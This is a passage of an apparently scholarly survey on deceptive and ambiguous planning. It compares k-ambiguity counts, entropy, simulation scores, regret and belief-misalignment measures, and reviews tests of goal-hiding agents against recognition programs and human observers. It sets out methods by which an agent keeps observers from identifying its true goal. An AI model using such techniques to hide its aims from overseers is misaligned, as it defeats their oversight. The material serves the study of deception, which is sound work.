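The routes that Bernardini and colleagues would choose on the grid have a similar weakness. The robot goes through (1, 4) to A, through (3, 4) to C, and through either cell to B. Their method has the robot choose at random among its routes to a destination. Suppose it has one route to A, one to C, and two to B, one through each cell. An observer who sees it at (1, 4) will then give A a probability of two thirds and B one third. The method guarantees that two destinations are still possible, but A is twice as likely as B.

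Repeating a task causes further trouble. Suppose the agent has the same true goal on two occasions, with *n* = 5 and *k* = 3, and chooses new decoys each time. If the observer can tell which three goals the planner chose on each occasion, she knows that the true goal is in both sets. Two decoys out of four make six possible pairs, and only one of these has no decoy in common with the first pair. The sets therefore share only the true goal with probability 1/6, and the observer then knows it for certain. They share two goals with probability 2/3 and all three with probability 1/6. If the goals began equally likely, her overall chance of guessing correctly is

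1/6 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/3 = 5/9,

or about 56 percent, compared with 33 percent after one occasion. The probability that only the true goal remains rises to 53 percent after three occasions, 75 percent after four and 88 percent after five.

The observer can do this only if the signals reveal the chosen sets, for instance because each plan leaves exactly three goals possible. In a port with five colours of crate, "received" followed by "loaded" would leave all five possible whichever decoys the planner chose, so the observer would gain nothing by comparing occasions. If the signals do reveal the sets, the agent can protect itself by keeping the same decoys as long as its goal stays the same.

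Kulkarni and colleagues say that an observer gains nothing by rerunning the planner with a different set of *k* goals. Their claim covers reruns after she has seen a single plan, but not the case where she sees a second plan for which the agent has changed its decoys. Bernardini and colleagues point out that an observer who watches several runs could learn the strategy of an agent using Keren, Gal and Karpas's method, and so recognise its goal earlier. They call Kulkarni and colleagues' method secure, meaning that the agent loses nothing if the observer knows the planner and reruns it with various goals.

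### The same dispute in privacy research

Changing decoys also cause a problem in database privacy, where the same person may appear in more than one k-anonymous table. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) describes an *intersection attack* on tables that different organisations have anonymised independently. Suppose a man has visited two hospitals. The first hospital's table shows that he has asthma, diabetes or hepatitis, and the second's shows that he has diabetes, gout or anaemia. Each table leaves three possibilities, but together they leave only diabetes.

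The paper measures the damage by how much the number of possible values falls when the attacker combines the tables. Much like the 1/*k* claim about goals, it assumes she has no other information and so treats the remaining values as equally likely.

Research on anonymous communication had already moved from counting to entropy. The usual measure was the size of the *anonymity set*, which contains everyone who could have sent a given message. In *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, Serjantov and Danezis (2002) accepted this measure for systems where everyone in the set is equally likely to be the sender, but objected to it for systems where some people are much more likely than others.

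Their main example is a *pool mix*, a server that collects messages and forwards them in random order, but always holds some back for the next round. Suppose it receives 100 messages in each round and holds back one. A message leaving the server today was probably sent today, but it might have been waiting for any number of rounds. The anonymity set therefore includes everyone who has ever used the server, and it grows without limit. The entropy settles at 6.725 bits, equivalent to about 106 equally likely senders. The best guess has a 1/101 chance of being right, only slightly better than 1/106, because each of today's senders has a probability of 1/101. If the server holds back ten messages, the set is no larger, but the entropy rises to the equivalent of about 140 senders.

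The same paper has a smaller example, closer in size to the port. Three people, A, B and C, might have sent a message, and an attacker who traces the possible routes gives them probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. She then learns that no message can pass through more than two servers, which rules out some routes and changes the probabilities to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The anonymity set still has three members, and the entropy falls only from 1.56 to 1.5 bits. But her best guess is now C instead of A or B, and it is right half the time, up from 37.5 percent.

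Tóth and colleagues made this kind of difference their main objection to entropy. In one of their examples, a system with 20 equally likely senders has the same entropy, 4.32 bits, as one with 101 possible senders where the real sender has a probability of 50 percent. An attacker's best guess will be right one time in 20 in the first system and half the time in the second. They argue that users care about the risk to their own messages, which an average can conceal. An average can also conceal the risk to an agent with one goal to hide.

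Using the count and entropy together wouldn't solve this. Tóth and colleagues compare the system with 101 senders to another in which ten people have a probability of about 8.7 percent each and the other 91 share the rest. The count and the entropy are the same in both, but the best guess has a 50 percent chance of being right in the first system and less than 9 percent in the second.

None of these measures shows how easily one more fact could undo the protection. Serjantov and Danezis describe a network in which any of five people might have sent a message to a recipient called S. If an attacker learns that a particular one of them wrote to someone else, she can work out exactly who wrote to S. They acknowledge that entropy doesn't solve this problem. A k-ambiguous plan can be just as fragile, since an informant who saw the colour of the loaded crate would reduce the count to one, however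 many goals there had been.

### What the count guarantees

Despite these weaknesses, the count has the advantage that one can verify it without knowing the observer's prior beliefs. To prove that a plan is k-ambiguous, its author can list a sequence of actions for each of *k* goals. Anyone with the planning model can run each sequence, check that it reaches its goal and compare its signals with those of the real plan. This takes only *k* times as many steps as the plan itself.

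An entropy figure is harder to check because it depends on what the observer believes and expects. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), for example, models an observer with a prior over the goals and a parameter for how much inefficiency she expects from the agent. A mistake in either could make a revealing route look safe. If the port's managers assumed equal priors, they would calculate that receiving a crate first leaves the observer with up to 1.58 bits of entropy. If she had in fact given red a 90 percent probability from the start and the signals favoured no colour, she would have 0.57 bits, but the count would still be three.

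The difficulty is greater if the observer suspects a trick, although her suspicion doesn't affect the count. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* notes that planning for such an observer would typically require game theory. Her probabilities would depend on how she thought the agent was choosing its plans, and the agent's choice would depend on her probabilities.

The count can also limit the odds of a correct guess if one knows roughly how uneven the observer's probabilities are. Suppose that at least *k* goals remain and that she thinks none of them more than *r* times as likely as any other. If her favourite has probability *p*, each of the others has at least *p*/*r*. The total can't exceed one, so

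*p* ≤ *r* / (*r* + *k* − 1).

When the goals are equally likely, *r* is 1 and the limit is 1/*k*, as Kulkarni and colleagues said. When one goal has 90 percent and two others have 5 percent each, *r* is 18 and the limit for *k* = 3 is 90 percent. Raising *k* to 10 with the same *r* would lower the limit only to 67 percent. The agent would need 37 possible goals to lower it to one third.

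## Counting compared with measures of false belief

The count and entropy both describe how undecided an observer is, but neither shows whether she is wrong, which requires comparing her beliefs with the true goal. Several measures make this comparison, but researchers disagree about what should count as deception, especially about whether an observer who ends up undecided has been deceived.

### Deceptive steps and the simulation score

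Besides sorting steps into truthful and deceptive ones, Masters and Sardina measure how far a step misleads the observer. They subtract the probability of the true goal from that of the likeliest decoy:

simulation = max *P*(decoy) − *P*(true goal).

The score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the agent is showing something false, zero means it is only hiding the truth, and a negative score means the step is truthful. The table gives the score for four posteriors over three goals, with the true goal listed first. The count is the number of goals with a probability above zero.

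| Posterior | Count | Entropy (bits) | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 3 | 0.28 | −0.94 |
| 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same count and the same entropy, but the observer is nearly certain of the truth in the second and of something false in the third.

The fourth row is complete deception with a count of one. This can't happen in Kulkarni and colleagues' model, because the observer never rules out the true goal. But it can happen to an observer who makes stronger assumptions. For example, the twelve-action blocks plan left one such observer certain of "D on C".

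A high simulation score also limits how much the observer can believe in the true goal. If the true goal has probability *p* and the score is *s*, the likeliest decoy has probability *p* + *s*. The two probabilities can't add up to more than one, so *p* is at most (1 − *s*)/2. With a score of 0.5, the observer gives the true goal at most 25 percent. We learn much less from a score of zero, because it can occur with two equally likely goals or with a hundred.

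A very small difference in probability can also separate truthful steps from deceptive ones. A step is deceptive if three goals are equally likely, but truthful if their probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, even though the observer knows almost nothing more.

### How close a deceptive agent can get

Masters and Sardina assess a whole route by how many of its steps are truthful and how near the agent is to its goal at the last deceptive point. They define a route's *density* as one divided by the number of truthful steps. On the grid with three goals in the top row, if a robot heading for A goes up first, only its last two steps are truthful, so the density is 1/2. If it goes left first, all six steps are truthful and the density is 1/6.

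The last deceptive point can't be arbitrarily close to the goal. Suppose the agent started at *s*, its true goal is *r*, and at some place *n* a decoy *g* is at least as probable as *r*. If the observer starts with equal priors and uses Masters and Sardina's simplified cost difference,

*c*(*n*, *g*) − *c*(*s*, *g*) ≤ *c*(*n*, *r*) − *c*(*s*, *r*).

If travel costs the same in both directions, going from *r* to *g* by way of *n* can't be cheaper than going directly, so *c*(*r*, *g*) ≤ *c*(*n*, *r*) + *c*(*n*, *g*). Together these give

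*c*(*n*, *r*) ≥ [*c*(*r*, *g*) + *c*(*s*, *r*) − *c*(*s*, *g*)] / 2.

If we calculate the right-hand side for each decoy and take the smallest value, no step within that distance of the true goal can deceive this observer. Masters and Sardina call the exact limit the *radius of maximum probability*. It can be slightly larger than the calculated distance because the map may have no location at exactly that distance.

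For a robot heading to A, the formula gives (2 + 6 − 4)/2 = 2 with B as the decoy and (4 + 6 − 6)/2 = 2 with C. Any place less than two moves from A is therefore truthful. If the robot goes up first, it passes through B, which is exactly two moves from A and where all three goals tie, so this route stays deceptive as close to A as any route can. If the true goal is B, the formula gives zero, so the robot can keep the three goals tied until the observer sees it stop.

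This limit applies to deception, not ambiguity. Bernardini and colleagues' route to A through (1, 4) leaves B possible until the last move. But with β = 1, Masters and Sardina's observer would already assign A a probability of 79 percent at (1, 4), so the step there is truthful.

### The objection that ambiguity is truthful

Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) argue in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* that ambiguity is not a kind of deception. They reason that an observer who thinks the true goal is one of several is correct, so an ambiguous action is "essentially truthful". Masters, a co-author, had counted a tie as deceptive in an earlier paper with Sardina. If the argument is right, no k-ambiguous plan in Kulkarni and colleagues' model deceives the observer, however large *k* is, because the true goal is always among those the observer still considers.

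Price and colleagues' formal definition concerns efficiency. An action is truthful if it could be the first step of an optimal plan from the current state to the true goal, and deceptive otherwise. The current state changes after every action, so one has to work out the optimal plans afresh each time. The definition needs no probabilities and no model of the observer. It leads to three measures of a plan:

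- The *deceptive quantity* is the share of its actions that are deceptive.
- The *deception cost* is the share of its cost that exceeds the cost of an optimal plan.
- The *deception score* is the quantity divided by the cost, or zero if the plan is optimal.

When every action costs 1, the score is the number of deceptive actions divided by the number of extra actions. Each deceptive action adds at least one extra action, so the score can't exceed 1. On an open grid, a move that isn't on a shortest route takes the agent one step further from its goal and adds two moves to its journey. Every plan with deceptive moves therefore scores exactly 0.5, however many it has. Price and colleagues print a score of 0.8 for some grid plans with one deceptive move, but this seems to be a mistake, because their figures imply plans of eight moves, and one move in eight is 0.125, not the 0.2 they give.

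The definition doesn't match the argument behind it. At the port with three colours of crate, the quickest way to get a red crate aboard is to load the one already there. Under the definition, receiving another crate first is deceptive and loading the red crate afterwards is truthful. Half the actions are deceptive and half the cost is extra, so the plan gets the highest possible score of 1. Yet the observer still has red on her list, so according to the argument she hasn't been deceived.

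A plan made only of truthful moves can also mislead an observer. A robot heading to A that goes up four times is always on a shortest route, so all its moves are truthful and its score is zero. But by then, an observer who expects a random choice among the shortest routes is 88 percent sure of B and only 6 percent sure of A, for a simulation score of 0.82. In Price and colleagues' tests, recognition programs failed to rank the true goal first for 31 to 72 percent of the average optimal plan, depending on the program and the domain.

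In effect, the deception score measures inefficiency of a particular kind. A clumsy agent with nothing to hide can do well on it.

Price and colleagues contrast their approach with a broader one from a 2020 survey that Masters also co-wrote. Under the survey's definition, an agent is deceptive if its behaviour "has the potential to mislead". Receiving a crate first clearly qualifies, since it could mislead anyone who expects the agent to act efficiently. But almost any behaviour could mislead someone, even if only an observer with a wrong map, so to be useful the definition has to specify which observers the behaviour could mislead.

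Chakraborti and colleagues take a middle position. They say that an agent that obfuscates hides its intentions from the observer but need not actively mislead her, and that a deceptive plan always obfuscates. (Their survey swaps the usual terms, using "simulation" for hiding the truth and "dissimulation" for showing something false.) Every successful deception does obfuscate if obfuscation means that the observer can't pick out the true goal. If it means keeping several goals plausible, the fourth row of the table is a counterexample, because the observer there has only one goal left and it is the wrong one.

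Their distinction suits k-ambiguous plans better than either of the other views. A count of at least two shows that the agent has obfuscated its goal, but not whether it has also misled anyone.

### An observer who was right to begin with

An observer may already have a correct belief about the agent's goal before the agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists as disputed whether deception must aim to create false beliefs or could aim to keep people from acquiring true ones. Taking away a true belief that someone already holds falls somewhere between the two.

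Suppose the port's managers receive a crate and then load a red one, and five observers hear the same two reports. Three of them think the order of events is no evidence of the managers' goal. The other two expect the managers to act efficiently, and think managers who wanted red would be 1/18 as likely to wait for a delivery as managers who wanted blue or green. Probabilities are listed in the order red, blue, green.

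| Observer | Before | After | Simulation | Change in probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, expects efficiency | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | −0.57 |
| Undecided, expects efficiency | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.03, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Right, ignores order | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Undecided, ignores order | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
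| Wrong, ignores order | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 |

The count is three for every observer. By Price and colleagues' argument, none of them has been deceived, because they all still consider red possible. This is hard to accept in the first observer's case. She was 90 percent sure of the truth, and if she had to guess now, she would be wrong two times in three. The plan worked because she has a false belief about the managers' habits, although she hasn't acquired one about which crate is aboard.

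On the broader view, the verdict is also the same for all five observers, because the plan has the same potential to mislead anyone watching. Like the count, the verdict depends only on the plan, so it can't show that only the first two observers lost anything.

The simulation score differs between observers, but it mixes the plan's effect with what they already believed. It is highest for the last observer, who was wrong from the start and learned nothing. The first and fourth both score zero, although the plan made one of them lose a correct belief and had no effect on the other. The change in the probability an observer gives the true goal is a better measure of the plan's effect. By this measure, the plan in the simpler two-crate port slightly affected even the observer who kept favouring the correct crate, since her probability for red fell from 90 to 82 percent.

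### Intent

None of these measures depends on why the agent acted as it did. If the managers received a crate first only because the delivery truck was blocking the ramp, the count and the posteriors would be the same, but few people would call the delivery order deceptive.

Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, give a formal definition that includes intent, for agents in games whose causes and effects can be drawn as a graph. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it in three conditions. An agent deceives a target about some proposition if:

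1. the agent intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the agent does not believe it.

Both belief and intention are defined by behaviour. The target believes something if she acts as though she had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently if she had observed it to be false. The agent intends a result if it would be content with some other policy were that result guaranteed anyway.

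Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. One side is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. It defends or retreats, and then its enemy decides whether to attack, which pays off only against a weak opponent. The first side gains 2 if it isn't attacked, and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. If the enemy attacks only when the first side retreats, a weak side gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends. This meets all three conditions. The enemy acts as if its opponent were strong, which is false, the weak side knows this is false, and it would rather have retreated if the enemy were certain not to attack.

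Both types defend, so both remain possible, and the enemy's probability that its opponent is strong is 0.9 before and after. By Price and colleagues' argument the enemy hasn't been deceived, and the change in probability is also zero. Sahbane and colleagues count this ambiguous signal as deception because they compare the weak side's policy with an honest one, under which a weak side would have retreated and revealed that it was weak. A k-ambiguous plan could be deceptive in the same way, if the agent chose it to influence what the observer does and she then acts on a wrong goal.

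Defining belief by behaviour has the odd consequence that an observer can believe something she thinks is probably false. Suppose the observer at the two-crate port loses 1 by stopping the ship and gains 1.2 if she seizes a red crate. If she is 82 percent sure that red is aboard, she expects to gain 0.98 on average from stopping the ship, which is less than the 1 she would lose, so she lets it sail. She would have stopped it if she had seen a red crate go aboard. By the definition, she therefore believes that the crate is blue, although she thinks it is probably red.

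Some definitions leave out intent because it is hard to establish in a machine. In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to an action that benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes, and that belief doesn't match the sender's own. An observer who is undecided between red and blue doesn't share the managers' certainty about red. If that is enough of a mismatch, ambiguity counts as deception whenever it leads her to do something that suits the managers. But the survey also describes deception as inducing false beliefs, and by that description she would be deceived only if she came to favour blue.

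### Regret and human judgement

Another approach is to ask whether the observer would have been better off if she had never encountered the agent. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by the listener's *regret*:

regret = reward from acting on prior beliefs − reward after hearing the speaker.

A speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The printed equation has the two terms reversed, which contradicts the explanation that follows it.) The reward can depend on how well the listener's decisions turn out, on how accurate her beliefs are, or on both. A true statement can then count as deceptive if it leaves a misleading impression, and a false statement need not count as deceptive if it brings her closer to the truth.

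Suppose each observer of the three-colour port gets a reward of 1 for guessing the goal correctly. The observer who began 90 percent sure of red would have guessed correctly, but now has only a one in three chance of doing so, so her regret is 2/3. The undecided observer who expected efficiency has a regret of 1/3, because her chance falls from one in three to zero. The other three have no regret. Ambiguity is therefore deceptive when it takes away something the observer knew, and neutral if she knew nothing to begin with.

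In the war game, the enemy wouldn't have attacked on its prior beliefs either, so its regret is zero and the weak side's bluff is neutral. Ward and colleagues' definition makes the same bluff deceptive because it compares the agent's behaviour with an honest signal, while the regret measure compares it with no signal. An agent that hides its goal from someone who had no idea of it will generally look worse when compared with an honest signal.

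Abdulhai and colleagues tested how well regret matches people's judgments of deception. Fifty people each rated ten exchanges in each of three situations for deceptiveness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation between their ratings and three versions of regret, the last of which combines the other two by regression.

| Situation | Regret about outcomes | Regret about beliefs | Combined |
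|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Damage to beliefs matched the ratings better than damage to outcomes did in all three situations, which gives some support to measuring deception by what people believe. The combined version's advantage is weaker evidence, because a regression on two measures always fits the ratings it was trained on at least as well as a regression on either measure alone. The correlations for nutrition advice are also low, so much of what people found deceptive there must depend on something other than these measures.

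*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on conversations between language models, replaced regret with *belief misalignment*. This is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth after the conversation, minus the distance before it, divided by the number of things the speaker said. In one task, a seller might tell a buyer that a small house is spacious. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature of the house, and the score rises as those beliefs move away from the facts.

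Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations, and belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for counting false statements. The paper also tested a measure it calls regret, which is different from the 2024 measure. This regret is the average size of the change in the listener's beliefs, whether for better or worse, so a correction could score as high as a lie. Its correlation was still 0.74, which suggests that the conversations were a weak test of whether a measure can distinguish misleading someone from informing them. The researchers also used belief misalignment as a penalty in training a small model, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.11, from 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its task completion score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

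Applied to goals, belief misalignment depends only on the change in the probability of the true goal, so leaving an observer undecided and convincing her of something false differ only in degree. If the truth is (1, 0, 0) and she gives the true goal probability *p*, the absolute differences between her beliefs and the truth add up to 2(1 − *p*). The sum is the same whether the remaining probability is on one decoy or spread over ten. If red is the true goal, an observer who gives red, blue and green a third each is as misaligned as one who gives red a third and blue two thirds, although the simulation score is zero for the first and 1/3 for the second.

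That gives limited support to treating ambiguity as deceptive, because the people in these studies rated conversations, where speakers often said untrue things, rather than agents that said nothing and acted in a way that fitted several goals.

### What the observer loses

An opponent's beliefs matter mainly because she acts on them. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, point out that measures based only on belief can't show how much deception a mission needs. They model a game in which an attacker travels to one of two goals while a defender, who sees every move, assigns resources to the goals. She can't move resources once she has placed them, and the attacker wants as few as possible at its true goal.

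If the defender knew the goal, she would put everything there. Rostobaya and colleagues measure the deception by the share of this ideal defence that she loses through not knowing:

value of information = (*U*_known − *U*) / *U*_known,

where *U* is the average amount that ends up at the true goal.

On the grid with only A and C as goals, each goal is six moves from the start. If the defender can post one guard per move and knows the goal, she posts all six guards there. The attacker goes up four times and then turns. If she doesn't know the goal and both are equally likely, on average two of her first four guards are in the right place. She posts the last two correctly, so she has four guards at the true goal and loses a third of the defence. If she starts out 90 percent sure of A, and A is the goal 90 percent of the time, she posts her first four guards there. She ends up with six guards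 at the true goal nine times in ten and two the rest of the time, an average of 5.6, and loses only about 7 percent. The attacker takes the same routes in both cases, and both goals remain plausible for the same four moves.

In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender allows for tricks. She chooses the likelier goal with a probability that depends on how much new progress the attacker has just made towards it. The attacker sometimes randomises between a direct route and one that first approaches the wrong goal.

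Rostobaya and colleagues compared this attacker with two simpler ones on 20 × 20 grids with randomly placed obstacles, using 200 maps for each obstacle density. One kept the two goals as close to equally likely as it could, and the other exaggerated by heading for the wrong goal. Both did worse than the equilibrium attacker, but the ambiguous one did better than the exaggerating one. Against an opponent who expects deception, the method that Price and colleagues call truthful therefore did more damage than the one meant to create a false belief. In this game, a long detour towards the wrong goal also hurts the attacker by giving the defender more time to build up her defences.

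## Tests on recognition programs and on people

The measures in the previous sections describe what an observer would conclude if she reasoned in a particular way. Several research groups have tested whether ambiguous behaviour delays or misleads observers in practice, using goal-recognition programs and people. They all used conditions on probabilities rather than the k-count, usually requiring that the true goal and a decoy seem about equally likely. Their observers also saw every move up to the point where they had to answer, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues' plans work only on observers who see less. The results are therefore evidence about ambiguity in general, and only indirectly about k-ambiguous plans.

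### Programs as observers

Masters and Sardina tested their routes on 50 problems, each with four possible destinations, on two maps from computer games. The observer was a program that used Ramírez and Geffner's method to assign each destination a probability and made no allowance for deception.

For each problem, they compared the shortest route with four deceptive ones. One showed the observer something false by visiting a decoy before the true destination. The other three were meant to hide the truth. They went to a tipping point, where the true destination and a decoy are equally probable, and then on to the true destination. The simplest took the shortest way to the tipping point, another leaned towards the decoy where possible, and the third avoided every step at which the true destination would be the most probable.

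The table gives the percentage of routes still deceptive at each stage, where a route is deceptive if the true destination was not the single most probable one. The stages are fractions of the route up to the radius within which this observer can't be deceived.

| Route | Average cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
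| Through a decoy | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Through the tipping point | 245.2 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Same, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Same, avoiding truthful steps | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even the shortest routes, which were not planned to deceive, were usually deceptive at first. By the halfway stage, the shortest route was deceptive in 40 percent of problems, while the simplest tipping-point route was deceptive in 76 percent and was 14 percent longer. Avoiding truthful steps worked as well as visiting a decoy, and added 15 percent to the length of the shortest route instead of 74 percent.

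That perfect score was almost guaranteed, though, because the planner chose its steps using nearly the same probabilities as the observer. The test also counts a tie and a large lead for a decoy as equally deceptive, so it can't distinguish an undecided observer from a mistaken one. Masters and Sardina expected that a person who saw the agent pass through a decoy without stopping would know at once that it was not the destination, whereas the program remained deceived until the tipping point.

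Price and colleagues used two observers that their planners did not use. One, called Mirroring, ranks each goal by comparing the optimal plan that includes the observed actions with the optimal plan overall. The other also uses *landmarks*, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. The tests covered ten problems in each of three domains, with three candidate goals per problem.

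To produce ambiguity, they sent the agent through a *centroid*, a state with the lowest average cost of reaching the candidate goals. The first part of the plan is then the same whichever goal the agent has. Another version left the true goal out of the calculation, which moves the centroid towards the decoys. They also tried sending the agent through the decoy nearest to the true goal. The table shows the average percentage of each plan during which the program failed to rank the true goal first, with Mirroring before the slash and the landmark version after it.

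| Plan | Grid with locks and keys | Blocks | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 72 / 31 | 54 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Through the centroid of all goals | 79 / 69 | 60 / 42 | 48 / 41 |
| Through the centroid of the decoys | 85 / 73 | 60 / 57 | 83 / 78 |
| Through a decoy | 92 / 83 | 87 / 79 | 90 / 91 |

On the grid, going through the centroid of all the goals more than doubled the failures of the landmark version. It made little difference in the other two domains, especially logistics, where failures rose by four points for one program and one point for the other. Leaving the true goal out of the calculation made logistics plans far harder to recognise but also longer, with an average cost of 22.9 compared with 16.7.

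Percentages can make longer plans look more deceptive than they are. An optimal logistics plan cost 13.7 on average. If every action costs 1, multiplying the averages suggests that Mirroring ranked the true goal first for about 7.7 actions of the optimal plan and 8.7 actions of the ambiguous plan, which goes through the centroid of all goals. The ambiguous plan kept the agent unrecognised for about two actions longer, but also left it recognised for about one action more. It was therefore slightly better than the optimal plan for an observer who needs time to respond once she knows the goal. A plan through a decoy left her only about two actions.

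*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that uses entropy to create ambiguity. The agent first learns the expected reward of each action for every candidate destination. At each step, it considers the actions that make progress towards its true destination and picks the one that leaves the observer's posterior with the highest entropy. It drops a decoy from the calculation when moving towards it would no longer make sense, because trying to keep every decoy plausible makes the agent zigzag. The number of goals it keeps plausible therefore shrinks along the route, whereas *k* is a minimum that must hold at the end.

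The observer was again a program that made no allowance for deception. Liu and colleagues tested agents on 40 navigation problems, with three or five destinations, and on ten maps from the game Pac-Man. They averaged the simulation score over each route; the score is negative when the true goal is in the lead. Honest agents scored −0.24 and ambiguous agents −0.16, so ambiguity cut the true goal's lead by a third. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because its p-value was 0.04 and a standard correction for the three comparisons with the honest agent would require a value below about 0.017.

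Two other agents sometimes made moves that were irrational for every goal. They scored −0.13 and −0.009, but the more irrational one sometimes took more than four times as long as the honest agent to arrive.

The ambiguity method also depends on how the agent learns. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) found that the method doesn't work for agents with no model of their environment, because these agents explore the wrong places during training. Lewis and Miller's revised agent behaves deceptively while it is still learning, so it explores the places a deceptive route would use. On navigation problems, it did about as well as the original method does with a model.

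### People guessing a destination

People asked to design a deceptive movement rarely choose an ambiguous one. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, had six people draw paths for a dot that was trying to hide its goal. They exaggerated the movement towards a wrong goal in 67 percent of cases, switched between goals in 14 percent and kept the goal ambiguous in about 5 percent. A professional animator also preferred to suggest the wrong goal, because the viewer would then believe in it for longer and with more confidence.

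Dragan and colleagues then compared the three strategies. Their ambiguous path keeps the difference between the probabilities of two goals as small as possible at every moment, which makes it a probabilistic counterpart of *k* = 2. They recruited 360 people online and kept the 313 who passed a control question. Each person saw one video of a dot following one of the paths, cut off at one of six points. They then chose between the two goals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. There were 18 combinations of path and stopping point, so about 17 people saw each.

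Exaggeration deceived the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all the differences were statistically significant. With exaggeration, people became less accurate as the movement went on. With ambiguity, about half chose correctly throughout.

Viewers would be right half the time if they were all undecided and guessing, but also if half were sure of the right goal and half were sure of the wrong one. Their comments suggest a mixture. Many said they were unsure, but Dragan and colleagues were surprised by how many felt certain that the dot was "clearly" heading for one goal when it was moving straight between them. A path can therefore be perfectly balanced in the planner's model and still give some viewers a false belief and others an equally confident true one.

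People can also be misled without realising that anyone meant to mislead them. In a game against a robot arm, 12 people tried to guess which of two bottles it would take. The arm exaggerated its movement towards the wrong bottle. Seven thought it was deceiving them on purpose. Of the other five, three attributed the odd movement to the way the arm worked.

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, define a form of ambiguity that is closer to the k-count than any of the measures above. The agent pays a penalty at each place, equal to

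Σ |*P*(*G*) − *P*(*G*′)|, summed over all ordered pairs of goals.

If *m* of the *n* goals are equally likely and the rest have probability zero, the probability of each likely goal differs from that of each unlikely goal by 1/*m*. There are 2*m*(*n* − *m*) ordered pairs of a likely and an unlikely goal, so the penalty is 2(*n* − *m*). With four goals, the penalty falls from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0 as the number of equally likely goals rises from one to four. When an observer's probabilities are evenly balanced in this way, minimising the penalty is the same as maximising the count.

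Savas and colleagues tested only exaggerated paths on people, not ambiguous ones, citing Dragan and colleagues' finding that exaggerated paths are more deceptive. In one study, 320 people watched part of a route through a small grid with two goals, and routes from the new method led to ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest route. In another, 240 people watched routes on a grid with four goals and named the most likely and second most likely goals.

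Asking people for two guesses helps separate doubt from error. Someone who names a decoy first and the true goal second may be close to undecided, but someone who names the true goal in neither guess is further from the truth. The new method was not significantly better than Dragan and colleagues' exaggeration method on the first guess alone, but it was significantly better at keeping the true goal out of both guesses.

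Liu and colleagues tested ambiguous routes on people, and warned them in advance that the agent might hide its destination. Each of the 69 participants saw 38 partial routes, chosen at random from 480, and estimated how likely each destination was. The routes stopped a quarter, half or three quarters of the way along.

After a quarter of the route, people guessed either agent's destination little better than chance. After three quarters, with three possible destinations, they were slightly more accurate about the ambiguous agent than about the honest one. The difference was less than three percentage points, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise. But there was no sign that ambiguity was still hiding the agent's destination. With five destinations, the deceptive agents did better.

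The warning seems to have caused some errors. Early in the route, participants on average thought some decoy was likelier than the honest agent's real destination, presumably because they expected a false lead. The recognition program never made this mistake about the honest agent. A forewarned person may therefore favour the wrong goal even when the agent has done nothing to mislead her, so a comparison with an honest agent is needed to tell how much an agent's behaviour contributed.

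### People watching for danger

An observer doesn't always need to know the exact goal; a security guard, for example, may only have to decide whether to raise the alarm. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*. They recruited 30 people online and showed each of them 15 videos, which gave 430 valid trials after exclusions.

The videos came from three domains:

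- In a warehouse, robots push boxes into storage areas, but some may try to steal boxes by pushing them through a doorway.
- In a hospital, robots can go to charging points, but it is dangerous for them to touch an MRI scanner.
- In a delivery network, trucks and planes carry three kinds of chemical, which could make a bomb if all three reach the same place.

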